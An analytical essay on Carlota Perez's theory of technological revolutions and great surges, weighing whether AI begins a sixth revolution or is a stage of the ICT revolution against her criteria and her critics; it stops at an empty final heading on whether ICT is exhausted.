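# Carlota Perez on whether AI is a sixth technological revolution or part of the information and communication technology revolution

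## Perez's theory of technological revolutions

Carlota Perez is a Venezuelan economist of innovation. She argues that industrial economies change through technological revolutions, which are clusters of interrelated technologies, industries and infrastructure that each transform the whole economy over about half a century. She counts five of them since 1771. The latest is the information and communication technology (ICT) revolution, which she dates from 1971, and she regards artificial intelligence (AI) as a powerful new stage of it rather than the start of a sixth revolution. She bases this view on a general theory of how such revolutions begin, spread and end, most of which she developed long before the present AI boom.

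### From oil prices to great surges

Perez came to study technological revolutions through research on oil prices. In the mid-1970s, she told Lebdioui (2025) in *A Conversation with Carlota Perez*, she joined a research team in Venezuela studying why the price of a barrel had risen from about $2 to $7.50. Her task was to look for structural causes. She went through the main technologies developed since the car replaced the horse and found that all of them used oil or electricity or were made of petrochemical materials. She then asked how expensive oil would affect innovation. She expected microelectronics, which were already cheap and getting cheaper, to replace oil as the driver of innovation.

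Perez ran technological development at Venezuela's Ministry of Industry from 1980 to 1983. Also in the 1980s, she began working with Chris Freeman, an economist of innovation at the University of Sussex whom she later married. The Nasdaq boom of the late 1990s led her to study finance, and her book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002) connected it with her work on technology.

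Perez based much of her theory on the work of two earlier economists. In the 1920s Nikolai Kondratiev, a Russian, concluded from long series of prices and growth rates that market economies rise and fall in waves of 40 to 60 years. In *Business Cycles* (1939), Joseph Schumpeter attributed each wave to a burst of innovation, which entrepreneurs carried out with bankers' money and which destroyed old industries while building new ones. Perez kept the long time scale, the clusters of innovation and the partnership of entrepreneur and banker, but not Schumpeter's belief that markets recover by themselves. In her view, he overlooked the social harm that finance does in a boom and the state's role in repairing it.

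Perez also stopped defining the waves by upswings and downswings in gross domestic product (GDP). She explains in *From long waves to great surges* (2015) that the 1920s were the main difficulty. Schumpeter's dates put the decade in the downswing of the third wave, but the United States had high growth and a financial boom in those years, and most of the technologies behind the prosperity after 1945 began to spread then. Perez therefore followed the technologies instead. She calls the spread of one revolution through the economy and society a great surge of development. A surge follows the same S-shaped curve as a single successful product, slow at first, then fast, then slow again at maturity, except that a collapsing bubble breaks the curve in the middle.

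This change of measure makes the theory harder to test. Economists can test for waves in GDP with long statistical series, and Simon Kuznets objected as early as 1940 that Schumpeter had not proved that fifty-year cycles exist. Perez describes great surges as a historical narrative, and the evidence for them is mostly parallels between cases. Roehner (2003), in an otherwise admiring review of the 2002 book, noted how few cases there are. With five revolutions, a mechanism that has more than five parameters leaves no cases to test it with. He also wanted more numbers, since most of the book's tables were qualitative.

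### The five revolutions

In Perez's theory, each revolution starts with a "big bang", an innovation so impressive that it signals a whole new field of profit. The table follows Perez's *Technological revolutions and techno-economic paradigms* (2009) and gives each revolution's low-cost input, the energy source or material it depends on, and the new infrastructure that widened markets.

| Start and big bang | Core country | Low-cost input | New infrastructure |
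|---|---|---|---|
| 1771: Arkwright's cotton mill opens in Cromford | Britain | Water power | Canals, turnpike roads |
| 1829: test of the *Rocket* steam engine | Britain | Coal | National railways, telegraph |
| 1875: Carnegie's steel plant opens in Pittsburgh | United States and Germany, overtaking Britain | Steel | Transcontinental railways, steamship routes, worldwide telegraph |
| 1908: first Model T leaves Ford's Detroit plant | United States | Oil | Highways, airports, electricity networks |
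| 1971: Intel announces its microprocessor | United States | Microchips | Digital telecommunications, internet |

In Perez's account, technical change comes in bursts because the industries of a revolution mature at roughly the same time. Productivity gains shrink, markets fill up and profits come under pressure. Firms and investors then search hard for something radically new, and the parts of the next revolution, which may have existed for years at the margins, come together.

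The dates are approximate and unevenly spaced. The gaps between one big bang and the next are 58, 46, 33 and 63 years, and surges overlap, since the third was still maturing in Europe when the fourth began in Detroit. Perez has also changed some of her dates. She put the recession after the first bubble at 1793–97 in her 2015 chart and at 1797–1801 in a later one. She accepts this looseness and holds that the regularity lies in the type of process, not its length. The theory therefore cannot predict when the next revolution will start, and the 55 years since 1971 do not by themselves mean that a sixth is due.

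Other scholars divide the same history differently. Andrew Tylecote, who shares much of Perez's approach, starts his waves in 1780, 1850, 1896 and 1945 because he begins with the upswing in the economy. Three of those four dates fall close to the start of what Perez considers the second half of a surge. Perez and Murray Leach (2022), in *Technological Revolutions*, hold that one cannot judge such frameworks correct or incorrect, since each author asks a different question about the past. This limits what any count of revolutions can prove, and whether AI belongs to the fifth revolution or begins a sixth depends partly on which features of a revolution one chooses to track.

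### Installation, crash and deployment

Each surge has two halves with a crash between them. Perez calls the first half, which lasts two or three decades, the installation period. It is led by financial capital, meaning investors who hold money rather than factories and can move it to wherever returns look highest. Their mobility is useful at this stage because established firms have equipment and skills suited to the old technologies and are reluctant to write them off. Investors back new firms instead, and fierce competition shows which products and companies work. This competition also destroys jobs, skills and the livelihoods of whole regions, while new fortunes accumulate at the top.

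Perez (2017), in *Second Machine Age or Fifth Technological Revolution*, argues that this ends in a bubble because the new industries excite investors but are too limited a sector to use all their money profitably. Share prices stop reflecting what the companies earn, and eventually the market collapses. This happened in Britain with canals in the 1790s and railways in the 1840s. Investors lost money, but the canals and track remained, as did the knowledge of what the technology could do.

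The crash begins the turning point, a period of recession or slow, uneven growth. Earlier post-crash recessions lasted between two and thirteen years, and Perez considers the present turning point the longest yet. People who lost work or prospects in the installation period demand redress, sometimes from populist leaders, while those who gained defend their position. Governments may respond by regulating finance and reversing some of the inequality. They may also "tilt the playing field", Perez's term for using taxes, rules and public spending to make some directions of investment more profitable than others. Her economic argument for this is that a new technology has many possible uses, most of them risky for a firm that tries them alone. When many firms move in the same direction, they create suppliers, skills and customers for one another, which reduces the risk.

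If the turning point goes well, a deployment period of another two or three decades follows, in which the technologies spread into every sector. Production capital, meaning firms whose profits depend on making and selling particular things, takes the lead from finance, and the state guides it. Perez calls a deployment period with widely shared gains a golden age, though how widely the gains are shared has varied. The Victorian boom mainly benefited the industrial, commercial and professional classes, and most blue-collar workers in rich countries did not see similar gains until the boom after the Second World War.

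### The mass-production surge

The fourth surge is the best documented. Its big bang was the Model T, in 1908. Mass production, which gave the age its name, did not start at Ford until 1913, according to Eli, Hausman and Rhode (2023) in *The Model T*. The car then spread quickly, and by 1917 more than 40 percent of the cars on American roads were Model Ts. Eli and her co-authors find signs that it opened a new market among farmers and in poorer areas.

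In the 1920s money poured into cars, housing, radio, aviation and electricity. Assembly lines and farm machinery eliminated jobs on a large scale. In *Technological Revolutions and the Role of Government in Unleashing Golden Ages*, Perez (2012) uses tax data compiled by Thomas Piketty and Emmanuel Saez to point out that nearly half of all American income went to the top tenth of the population shortly before the 1929 crash. The stock market crashed at the end of October. *The U.S. Economy in the 1920s* records that a mild economic contraction had already begun that summer and that it accelerated after the crash. Real national product fell by 10.2 percent from 1929 to 1930.

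Perez dates the American turning point from 1929 to 1943. She suggests that resistance to the New Deal, President Franklin Roosevelt's programme of regulation and public spending, helped cause the long stagnation. Industry and government then had to work together during the Second World War, and she thinks this made business willing to accept the welfare state and Keynesian policy, in which government spending sustains demand. This is the most speculative part of her argument, because a world war is a very large event to fit into a recurring pattern, and one could equally conclude that the golden age might not have come without it.

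The post-war boom illustrates what she means by a direction. Mass production needed mass consumption, and suburban housing supplied it. Every new house meant another buyer for a car, refrigerator and washing machine, and more work for the makers of standard building materials. Strong unions raised wages, and unemployment insurance and other welfare measures let families keep buying when they lost a job. The Cold War made the military a second large customer for industry. Taxes were high, with a top American rate above 90 percent for several years under President Eisenhower, according to *Why everybody including business should support the Green New Deal*. The income share of the top tenth fell to about a third in the 1950s and 1960s.

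Perez and Murray Leach stress that poorer countries did not share in the boom but remained suppliers of raw materials, and that it seriously damaged the environment. By the late 1960s the surge was losing momentum. Perez's example is home appliances, a series that began with the refrigerator and the washing machine and ended with the electric can-opener and the electric carving knife. Then oil became expensive, and in the 1970s inflation and unemployment were both high.

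Piketty and others treat the equality of the post-war decades as an exception in the history of capitalism. Perez and Murray Leach reply that his American income series covers only one full surge, so a recurring reversal would look like a single event. Their reply is fair, but such a short series cannot confirm that the reversal recurs either. For the earlier surges, Perez and Murray Leach have to rely on social history, such as the first welfare measures in Germany in the 1880s and in Britain after 1906.

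### A new common sense

Perez uses the idea of a techno-economic paradigm to explain why a technological revolution changes even industries unrelated to its core products. A paradigm is the shared common sense about how best to produce, organise and invest. It forms as people use the new technologies, and it consists of a new pattern of costs, a new sense of where the profitable opportunities are, and new principles of organisation.

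Cheap oil was central to the cost structure of the mass-production surge, which favoured anything that used energy or synthetic materials freely. Engineers and buyers agreed on what counted as an improvement, so cars and aeroplanes in the 1950s and 1960s were supposed to become bigger and faster. Companies modelled their organisation on Ford's assembly line and Frederick Taylor's "scientific management", in which white-collar staff planned the work and blue-collar workers carried it out. They grew into pyramids with clearly defined tasks at each level. This structure spread well beyond manufacturing, and by the 1960s, Perez observes, a government ministry had much the same manuals and hierarchy as a large corporation. Public bodies typically lagged twenty to thirty years behind firms because they had no competitors to force them to change.

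Such a paradigm helps its own revolution but hinders the next one. Once managers, regulators and schools have adapted to large hierarchies and standard products, a technology that works best in flexible networks looks wrong to them. Perez sees this resistance as one reason why installation is so turbulent and why institutions need rebuilding halfway through a surge.

### What politics decides

Perez rejects technological determinism, the belief that technology dictates what happens to society, though her account of five parallel sequences invites that charge. When Lebdioui put it to her, she answered "Not at all." In her view, a technology opens a range of options, and competing economic, social and political forces then determine which are pursued. Society will accept only some of what is technically feasible, and only some of what it would accept is profitable. She gives the state so much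 weight because it can alter what is profitable.

Mass production is again her best evidence. Keynesian democracies, Nazi and fascist regimes and the Soviet Union all built on the same paradigm of assembly lines, cheap energy and large hierarchies, but they produced very different societies. In The Progressive Post she similarly compares countries in the age of steel, when Britain kept free trade and its empire, Germany organised its industry in cartels and the United States protected its own industry.

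Her denial is more convincing for the second half of a surge than for the first. She writes that a crash "inevitably" follows the installation bubble, and nothing in her account suggests that a government has ever prevented one. The golden age, however, depends on decisions that governments may make late, badly, or not at all.

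## What Perez requires of a technological revolution

Perez uses the term "technological revolution" more narrowly than most people who write about technology. Commentators have called green technology, cryptocurrencies and AI revolutions because each could disrupt many industries, but Perez requires more than that. Her basic definition comes from her 2002 book, and she quotes it in full in *What Is AI's Place in History?* (Perez, 2024) before applying it to AI.

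### The definition of 2002

Perez defines a technological revolution as a highly visible cluster of new technologies, products and industries that can transform the whole economy and drive its development for decades. The cluster consists of a "strongly interrelated constellation of technical innovations", a low-cost input that almost every industry uses, important new products and processes, and a new infrastructure.

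Perez considers the interrelation of technologies the key requirement. In her 2009 paper, she lists several ways they can be interrelated. They may draw on the same science and need similar skills. They may share suppliers and distributors, or be each other's main customers, as computers and semiconductors are. Adopting one product can also make it easier for consumers to adopt another. Once households had electricity for lighting and refrigeration, they could easily add radios and vacuum cleaners.

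The low-cost input must be reliably cheap and getting cheaper, so that producers and consumers come to use it intensively. Perez sometimes names more than one input for a revolution. In *Second Machine Age or Fifth Technological Revolution*, she lists electricity and plastics alongside oil for the mass-production surge, and information alongside microelectronics for the ICT revolution.

Perez and Murray Leach write of "new or redefined" industries and infrastructures because a revolution can include old industries that take on a new role. Coal mining and iron making were old trades by 1829, but they then began supplying railways and steam engines. The infrastructure has to widen markets and make transport or communication faster, more reliable and much cheaper.

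Perez qualifies parts of her definition, saying that a revolution "generally" includes a low-cost input and that its infrastructure "usually" improves transport and communications. The definition is therefore closer to a description of what her five cases share than to a list of requirements that a candidate must meet in full.

In 2009 Perez argued that a cluster of closely linked new industries deserves the name "revolution" only if it can also transform the rest of the economy. This happens when firms in older industries adopt the new techno-economic paradigm and reorganise around it, which raises their productivity.

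### Technologies, systems and revolutions

Much of Perez's argument depends on distinguishing three levels. A revolutionary technology is a single radical innovation with uses in many sectors, such as the computer. A technology system is a group of closely related radical innovations, such as computers and software. A technological revolution, which Perez also calls "a system of systems", contains many technology systems and spreads across the whole economy.

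Perez uses television as an example of how a system grows. Manufacturers began to make receivers and broadcasting equipment, and specialised suppliers emerged to serve them. The advertising, film and music industries changed, and new businesses sold and repaired the sets. In the ICT revolution, the first system formed around microprocessors, which companies initially used in calculators, games and control instruments. Minicomputers, personal computers, software, telecommunications and the internet followed, and each created a new system that depended on the others and enlarged their markets.

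Systems mature, as single products do. Innovations that arrive late in a system tend to be minor, but they can spread quickly because suppliers and users have already learned most of what they need. In Perez's example from American cars, air conditioning took 24 years from 1954 to reach 90 percent of the cars produced, while radial tyres, introduced in 1970, reached 90 percent of the market in less than eight. If she is right, rapid adoption is poor evidence that a technology has started a revolution, since a revolution that had already begun may have created the conditions for it.

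Many economists instead use the concept of a general-purpose technology, which resembles Perez's revolutionary technology. A general-purpose technology has uses in many sectors, keeps improving and stimulates innovation in the sectors that adopt it. The standard examples are steam power, electricity and ICT. Alessandro Nuvolari (2019), in *Understanding successive industrial revolutions*, argues that focusing on a few key technologies is too narrow to explain long-run growth. In 1870 steam engines made up only about 10 percent of the capital stock in British mining and manufacturing, and mining, textiles and metal manufacturing used nearly nine tenths of industrial steam power. His figures support Perez's view that one technology does not transform an economy on its own.

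### Three features and a condition on timing

Perez gave a shorter list of criteria in her October 2025 interview with Lebdioui. She named three features that make a set of technologies a revolution:

- It can increase productivity and reduce costs across the economy.
- There is strong synergy among the knowledge and skills that people need to use the technologies and to innovate with them.
- It provides a new infrastructure that greatly expands markets and makes them easier to reach.

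This list doesn't include the low-cost input separately, though a cheap input is one of the main ways costs fall across an economy. Synergy is the older requirement of interrelation with more emphasis on what people know. Someone who has learned microelectronics has a head start in computing, and advances in either field help the other. Perez concludes from the three features together that businesses invest in a revolution without much encouragement and explore it in every direction, because most directions are likely to be profitable.

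Perez also argues, in *A Sustainable Golden Age Could Lie Ahead* (2021), that a revolution comes together only when the previous one is exhausted "in terms of further productivity increases, new products and new markets". Her example is the 1970s, when mass production had lost momentum, Keynesian policies stopped working and the microprocessor appeared. She told Lebdioui that if governments had recognised this exhaustion, they would have known to support experiments with the new technologies while protecting people who lost their jobs.

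Unlike the three features, which describe what a revolution consists of, exhaustion is a claim about when a revolution can happen, and historical evidence could contradict it. A cluster with all three features might form while the old revolution still had decades of growth ahead. The fourth revolution comes fairly close to this, since it began while Europe was still in the golden age of the third. One could reply that exhaustion matters most in the country where the new revolution starts, but one would then need to show that the United States had reached exhaustion by 1908. Perez names the symptoms of exhaustion but does not say how severe they must be.

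The condition can also lead to circular reasoning. An analyst may infer that the old revolution is still under way because no new one has begun, and that no new one has begun because the old one is still under way. To avoid this, the analyst needs separate evidence that the old revolution is exhausted, such as falling productivity gains or saturated markets in the older industries.

### Plastics, electricity and steel

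Perez tests the distinction between a revolutionary technology and a technological revolution on three historical cases. In the 1930s industry developed polystyrene, nylon and synthetic rubber, and manufacturers in fields from textiles to construction began to replace natural materials with them. Packaging became cheaper and disposable products more common. Many workers' skills lost their value, and the new materials ruined the economies of several countries that exported natural ones.

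Despite these effects, Perez regards plastics as part of the mass-production revolution, which was then about halfway through its course. Her criteria support this view, since plastics were made from petrochemicals and so belonged with the oil industry, they suited factories that already made standard goods in huge numbers, and they brought no transport or communications network of their own.

Electricity is a harder case. From the 1870s, it began to free factories from a central steam engine, since each machine could draw its own power from the network. Plants grew larger and production became more reliable. Electric trams let cities spread, and electric lifts on steel cables made skyscrapers practical. Perez argues that electricity was not a separate revolution because it depended on cheap steel, which both electrical equipment and long-distance cables required. By the 1890s, in her account,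 electrical engineering had become one branch of the steel and heavy engineering revolution, alongside the metallurgical, chemical, civil and naval branches.

Dependence on earlier technologies is not enough to make a technology part of an earlier revolution, because every revolution depends on them. Microprocessors need electricity, but Perez does not conclude that the ICT revolution belongs to the age of steel. Her argument works only if she means dependence on a revolution that is still unfolding, so that the new technology and its supports develop together, as electricity and steel did in the 1890s. But electricity also satisfies much of her definition of a revolution. It had uses in every sector, it required a large network, and she lists it among the low-cost inputs of the next revolution. A historian who gave more weight to those facts and less to steel could reasonably start a revolution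 with electricity.

Bessemer steel was in use before the revolution that was built on it. In the 1860s, midway through the age of steam and railways, the Bessemer process gave engineers a substitute for iron, which was brittle and prone to rust. Engines became much more powerful, trains went further and faster, and shipbuilders could fit large sailing ships with stronger gear. Later improvements, including the open-hearth process, made steel the low-cost input of the third revolution. Perez therefore describes steel in the 1860s as "impressive and transformative, but not yet a revolution". Yet she dates the big bang, or start, of the third revolution to the opening of a Bessemer steel plant in 1875. In the decade or so between, the main changes were that steel became cheaper and more innovations developed around it.

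Perez concludes from these cases that a revolutionary technology either blends into the revolution of its day, as plastics did, or is a forerunner of the next, as steel and electricity were. Computers in the 1950s and 1960s were also forerunners, since they became central to a revolution only after the microprocessor made them cheap. The distinction is plausible in retrospect, but it would have been much less useful to an investor in 1865, who could not have known how far the price of steel would fall.

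### Why green technology fails the test

Perez strongly favours a green transition and expects it to change production and everyday life, but she denies that green technologies form a technological revolution. She sees them as separate solutions to a common problem. An expert in solar power is not necessarily an expert in wind power, and neither expert has a special advantage in regenerative agriculture, which aims to restore soil. Green technologies lack the synergy she finds among microelectronics, software and the internet. She regards environmental sustainability as a direction in which governments should steer all technologies.

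John Mathews, who takes a similar general approach to studying long-run technological change, disagrees with Perez and considers the switch to renewable energy the sixth revolution. Perez would reply that businesses did not pursue renewables of their own accord. She attributes cheap solar panels to a German policy that guaranteed solar producers a profitable price for the electricity they fed into the grid, and then to Chinese subsidies and economies of scale.

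Public money does not clearly distinguish the two cases, because Perez also credits the Cold War, and therefore military spending, with the main innovations behind the ICT revolution. She also seems to use "synergy" in two senses, shared knowledge and shared profitability. She told Lebdioui that green technologies can become synergistic if government policy makes them the most profitable choice. Governments can make many green investments profitable at once, but doing so does not give solar engineers the skills of wind engineers. Her argument is stronger if synergy means shared knowledge, the sense she used when she listed the three features.

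### Other criteria and other counts

Several well-known authors divide industrial history by different criteria, so they count different numbers of revolutions. The table, which follows the survey by Perez and Murray Leach, covers Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who wrote *The Second Machine Age* (2014); the American economist Robert Gordon; and Klaus Schwab, founder of the World Economic Forum.

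| Author | Count | Approximate starting dates | What decides the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and McAfee | 2 | Late 1700s, early 2000s | Whether machines replace muscle power or mental power |
| Gordon | 3 | 1750, 1870, 1960 | Clusters of inventions that raise productivity and living standards |
| Schwab | 4 | 1784, 1870, 1969, no date for the fourth | Changes in methods of production |
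| Perez | 5 | 1771, 1829, 1875, 1908, 1971 | Constellations of technologies, with their inputs, infrastructure and paradigm |

The criteria explain most of the differences. Schwab is interested in how factories work, so he puts steel, electricity and the assembly line into one revolution that lasts a century, and does not mention the car. Perez treats the car and the suburban life it made possible as central to a separate revolution. Gordon asks how much inventions improved Americans' daily lives. He finds the largest gains between 1920 and 1970, when electricity, running water and cars reached most households, and considers the information revolution minor by comparison.

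Some criteria for a technological revolution almost decide in advance whether AI is one. Brynjolfsson and McAfee begin their second age when AI can demonstrably replace highly skilled mental work, so AI opens a new era by definition. Perez agrees that digital technologies mechanise mental work, but she applies that description to the whole ICT revolution and so dates the change from 1971. She objects that a division into only two ages hides the swings in employment, inequality and government activity within each. She criticises Schwab for giving no cause for his revolutions and finding no recurring sequence in how they spread.

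### Can a count be wrong?

Nuvolari, an economist at the Sant'Anna School in Pisa, criticises Perez and Freeman's approach from the opposite side. He thinks it has too many revolutions and too rigid a chronology. The technologies behind each supposed wave have long lives, in some cases more than a century, so they are hard to match to waves of economic growth that last about fifty years.

Steam is his main example. Its development ran from Thomas Newcomen's engines in the early 18th century to the end of the 19th, with a major break when engineers adopted high-pressure steam. Steam's share of the capital stock in British mining and manufacturing was about 7 percent in 1830, 10 percent in 1870 and 12 percent in 1907. Perez's age of steam and railways ends in 1874, when that share was still rising.

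Part of this criticism applies more to Freeman than to Perez, who stopped tying her surges to GDP growth. Nuvolari acknowledges this but points out that she still connects each surge to a major financial crisis. Perez can also accommodate the long life of steam, because she and Murray Leach list the full development of the steam engine, for steel ships, among the technologies of the third revolution. That blurs the border between the second and third revolutions, though.

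Nuvolari's other complaint, which is harder to answer, is that Freeman and his colleagues describe how technologies stimulate one another and the wider economy but have not measured these effects systematically.

He prefers the traditional scheme of three industrial revolutions, each with a "development block" at its centre. The Swedish economist Erik Dahmén introduced this term for activities that complement and stimulate one another. In the ICT revolution the block consists of semiconductors, computers, software and networking equipment. The concept is very close to Perez's interrelated constellation, but it doesn't include her timetable.

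Perez and Murray Leach hold that such frameworks are theories, which one cannot judge correct or incorrect. This is a good reply to anyone who insists that the true number of revolutions is three. But historians can still test the factual claims that Perez attaches to her count by checking whether steam was still spreading after 1874, whether a crash occurred in the middle of each surge, and whether the old industries were exhausted before new ones took over. Perez and Murray Leach also do not treat all frameworks as equally good in practice. They criticise Brynjolfsson and McAfee's scheme for leaving out the role of government, and they recommend their own as a better guide to policy.

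Their concession also means that neither the statement "AI is a technological revolution" nor its denial can be assessed without a definition of "technological revolution". Schwab can place AI in a fourth revolution and Perez can place it in the fifth without contradicting each other, provided that each applies their stated criteria consistently. Perez's claim could still be wrong within her own framework, for instance if AI turned out to have its own low-cost input and infrastructure and ICT had already run its course.

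The answer does not depend heavily on how many revolutions one counts. Nuvolari counts three, but he reached the same conclusion as Perez without using her chronology. Writing before the present AI boom, he judged the technologies on Schwab's list, which include AI, to be recent or possible developments of ICT.

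## Why Perez places AI inside the ICT revolution, and the objections

In her March 2024 essay, Perez argues that AI belongs to the ICT revolution and is "certain" to become an integral part of it. She divides that revolution into two stages so far. The first was microprocessors, computers and software. The second was the internet and the globalisation it enabled, which followed in the 1990s after the US government handed the internet over to the private sector. She suggests more tentatively that AI, robotics and the Internet of Things (machines and everyday objects connected to the internet) "may well" be a third.

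Perez expects AI to create new technology platforms and to transform or eliminate many industries, and she compares it to plastics in the mass-production revolution. She also finds it understandable that most people see AI as a new revolution. The ICT revolution has already spanned generations, and only people who were at least adolescents in 1971 can remember how it began.

Perez placed AI inside the ICT revolution before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In February of that year, she and Murray Leach published an updated version of a table from her 2002 book. The updated table lists AI, robotics and the Internet of Things among the technologies of the fifth revolution, and "data as raw material" among the principles of its paradigm. Her classification was therefore not a response to ChatGPT, but she also made it without knowing what later systems could do, and those systems are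 the main reason others disagree with her.

In *Is AI the “Big Bang” or Merely a “Turning Point”?* (2025), the technology journalist John Battelle puts the question in Perez's terms. If the internet revolution has reached saturation, he reasons, AI looks like the big bang of the next one. Otherwise, AI may be the technology that leads from decades of disruption to a period in which people reap the benefits. He sides with Perez, provided that AI gives mastery of data to all of society and not only to an elite. But that condition concerns whether a golden age follows, and AI could enrich a small elite and still belong to the ICT revolution. Battelle also stretches Perez's term “turning point”, which she uses for a period of institutional conflict, not a technology.

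### Dependence on chips and the internet

Perez's main premise is that AI could not work without the internet, and the internet could not work without powerful chips and computers. Nobody disputes this, but ICT also depended on earlier technologies and was still a revolution of its own.

Michael Burnett, who writes about technology investment, uses the same facts to reach the opposite conclusion. *Understanding Technological Revolutions* (Burnett, 2026) adds a sixth surge to Perez's five and dates it from 2020–2022, when OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 and then ChatGPT. Burnett notes that AI had been developing since the 1950s but became economical only when the ICT revolution supplied cheap chips, cloud computing and large amounts of data. He describes the two surges as "stacked, not separate". Perez's own theory allows a new revolution to form inside an old one.

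A better argument for Perez is that AI and the technologies it depends on are still changing together. In *Will AI Generate a New Schumpeterian Growth Wave?*, an essay in the magazine American Affairs, Schwartz and Robinson (2024) describe how the large technology companies have moved into chip design, built data centres and secured their own energy supplies. Microsoft, for example, made a deal to restart the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. By contrast, electricity supply was already a mature industry when the microprocessor arrived, so engineers did not have to rebuild the grid for it.

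One would expect this joint development within a single revolution, but it can also happen in the transition between two, as it did when Bessemer steel improved the trains of the railway age. AI's dependence on ICT shows that AI grew out of that revolution, but not that it will remain part of it.

### The mechanisation of mental work

Perez also groups AI with earlier digital technologies because they all mechanise mental rather than manual work. But she counts the four revolutions before 1971 separately, even though they all mainly mechanised manual work. The mechanisation of mental work could likewise span more than one revolution.

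In Perez's account, those four revolutions were separate because each had its own inputs, infrastructure and common sense about how to organise production. The objection to her second premise is therefore strongest if AI changes that common sense, and AI that does research is most likely to change it. In an economic analysis of AI, Aghion, Jones and Jones pointed out that it may change how people create new ideas and technologies as well as how they produce goods and services. Economists call such a technology an "invention in the method of invention". If machines did much of the inventing, the economy might need very different firms, laboratories and universities than it would if computers only helped people to invent.

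OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measures how much coding agents (AI systems that carry out programming tasks in many steps) speed up the company's research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the agents worked without human help and completed an estimated 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. The success rate also varied by type of work. It was 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

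These are large gains for seven months, though the agents still failed at, or needed help with, most tasks in both groups. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself says people are "still central to AI development".

Other observers disagree about how to interpret the trend. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, concludes in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on METR's benchmark with data from real work. At a success rate of 80 percent, the forecast tasks are 33 times as long as those OpenAI's agents manage in practice, and 41 times as long as those at Google.

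Whether AI is a sixth revolution in Perez's sense depends less on agents' success rate than on how firms use them. Agents that finish a third or half of a researcher's shorter tasks still fit into an ordinary software company. A new paradigm would change how companies in every industry organise themselves, as the ICT revolution did when networks began to replace large hierarchies.

Burnett believes this has begun. He reports that software companies are switching from a fixed price per user to prices based on use or results, and that they now compete for customers' payroll budgets instead of their IT budgets. But his evidence comes mostly from companies that sell software, and a paradigm has to spread among the companies that buy software.

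Schwartz and Robinson see a wider change. In the ICT era, leading firms kept the patents, brands and designs and outsourced most production. Now the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD control much of their own supply chains, and Ford is moving the same way. A general return to vertical integration would break with the ICT paradigm. But they trace much of the shift to the needs of electric vehicles and to shortages after Covid and the invasion of Ukraine, so AI is at most one cause among several.

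### One technology or a constellation

Perez's third premise is that no single technology, however powerful, can start a revolution. This follows from her definition, and it would be enough to exclude AI if AI meant only a set of language models. But Schwartz and Robinson propose a sixth wave that would combine AI with renewable energy, new biotechnology and new materials, with electric vehicles as its means of transport. In their account, the fifth wave, which combined ICT with the genetic engineering that began in 1973, is now ending.

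They explain how some of these technologies support one another. Google's AlphaFold 3 predicts the shapes of proteins and other biological molecules. Cheap genetic sequencing lets scientists confirm the predictions, while gene editing and mRNA techniques let them build the proteins. Similar methods could produce new materials, such as artificial spider silk to replace cotton and petrochemical fibres. AI needs a lot of energy, and they expect renewable sources to supply it ever more cheaply, sometimes next to the computers.

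Their package is a much stronger candidate for a revolution than AI alone, but some of its parts are more closely connected than others. Data centres may become a major market for solar and wind power, but a solar engineer has no head start in machine learning, so the link fails Perez's test of shared knowledge. AI and biotechnology pass the test more easily because protein design now draws on both.

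But Perez can argue that the connection with biotechnology belongs to the ICT revolution. The 2022 table already places "computer-aided biotechnology and new materials" in the fifth revolution, and her 2024 essay includes gene editing and quantum computing among the technologies that microelectronics and the internet made possible. Schwartz and Robinson themselves note that the drug industry benefited from chip makers' chemical engineering skills during the ICT wave. AI may well be part of a constellation, but it is much harder to show that this constellation is separate from ICT.

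### AI and the three features

To meet Perez's three criteria for a technological revolution, AI would have to raise productivity and cut costs across the economy, show strong synergy in knowledge and skills, and provide a new infrastructure that expands markets.

The use of AI is growing fast. Li Xunlei, chief economist at the Chinese broker Zhongtai Securities, believes the world is in the early years of an AI cycle that may last about 50 years. In *李迅雷：投资主线还是要拥抱AI革命，这轮周期长达50年* (2026), he reports that China's daily use of tokens, the small units of text that AI models process, has grown more than a thousandfold in two years. Burnett estimates that token use at the main commercial providers is growing about twelvefold a year. But token counts exaggerate the spread of AI among businesses, because an agent working on a long task uses far more tokens than a chatbot answering a question.

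The effect on productivity is less clear. Li states that AI has raised firms' efficiency by 14 to 26 percent and contributes about half a percentage point to annual growth in the United States. He does not identify the firms or explain how the gain was measured. He also attributes a considerable part of American growth to investment in AI, but building a data centre adds to GDP whether or not the centre makes its users more productive.

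Field tests have found productivity gains in writing, programming and call-centre work, but Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) consider generative AI's future effect on productivity uncertain. They contrast general-purpose technologies with the light bulb, which raised productivity growth only until the market was full. AI partly meets the requirement of raising productivity across the economy, since it can cut costs in several kinds of work, but nobody has established a lasting economy-wide gain. This is weak evidence against a new revolution, because computing also took decades after 1971 to affect the wider economy.

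AI clearly has synergy with other information and communication technologies, which supports Perez's view more than her critics'. She told Lebdioui that expertise in microelectronics, computers, software, the internet and AI is mutually reinforcing. The people best placed to improve AI already work in the industries of the ICT revolution.

Infrastructure is the most doubtful feature. AI reaches its users over the internet, which Perez already counts as the infrastructure of ICT. Data centres are a huge addition, and Li expects those for AI to use about 10 percent of all electricity by 2035. But they resemble power stations more than canals or railways, because they supply a service and do not themselves connect buyers with sellers.

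Perez has not always applied this feature so strictly. The table in Perez and Murray Leach lists water power, oil pipelines and electricity networks as infrastructure, and a worldwide network of data centres could qualify by that looser standard. To meet the stricter standard of the 2025 interview, the network would have to open up markets that the internet has not, and there is little sign of that so far.

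Burnett also proposes intelligence as the low-cost input for the sixth surge. Its price is falling, as Perez's definition requires. Li estimates in *李迅雷：AI科技革命是一轮长达50年的大周期* (2026) that the cost of using a token drops by about half each year. A supporter of Perez would answer that cheap intelligence is only a new form of cheap information processing, and that chips produce both. This answer isn't decisive, because steelmakers needed coal, yet Perez treats coal and steel as the inputs of different revolutions.

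### Whether ICT is exhausted

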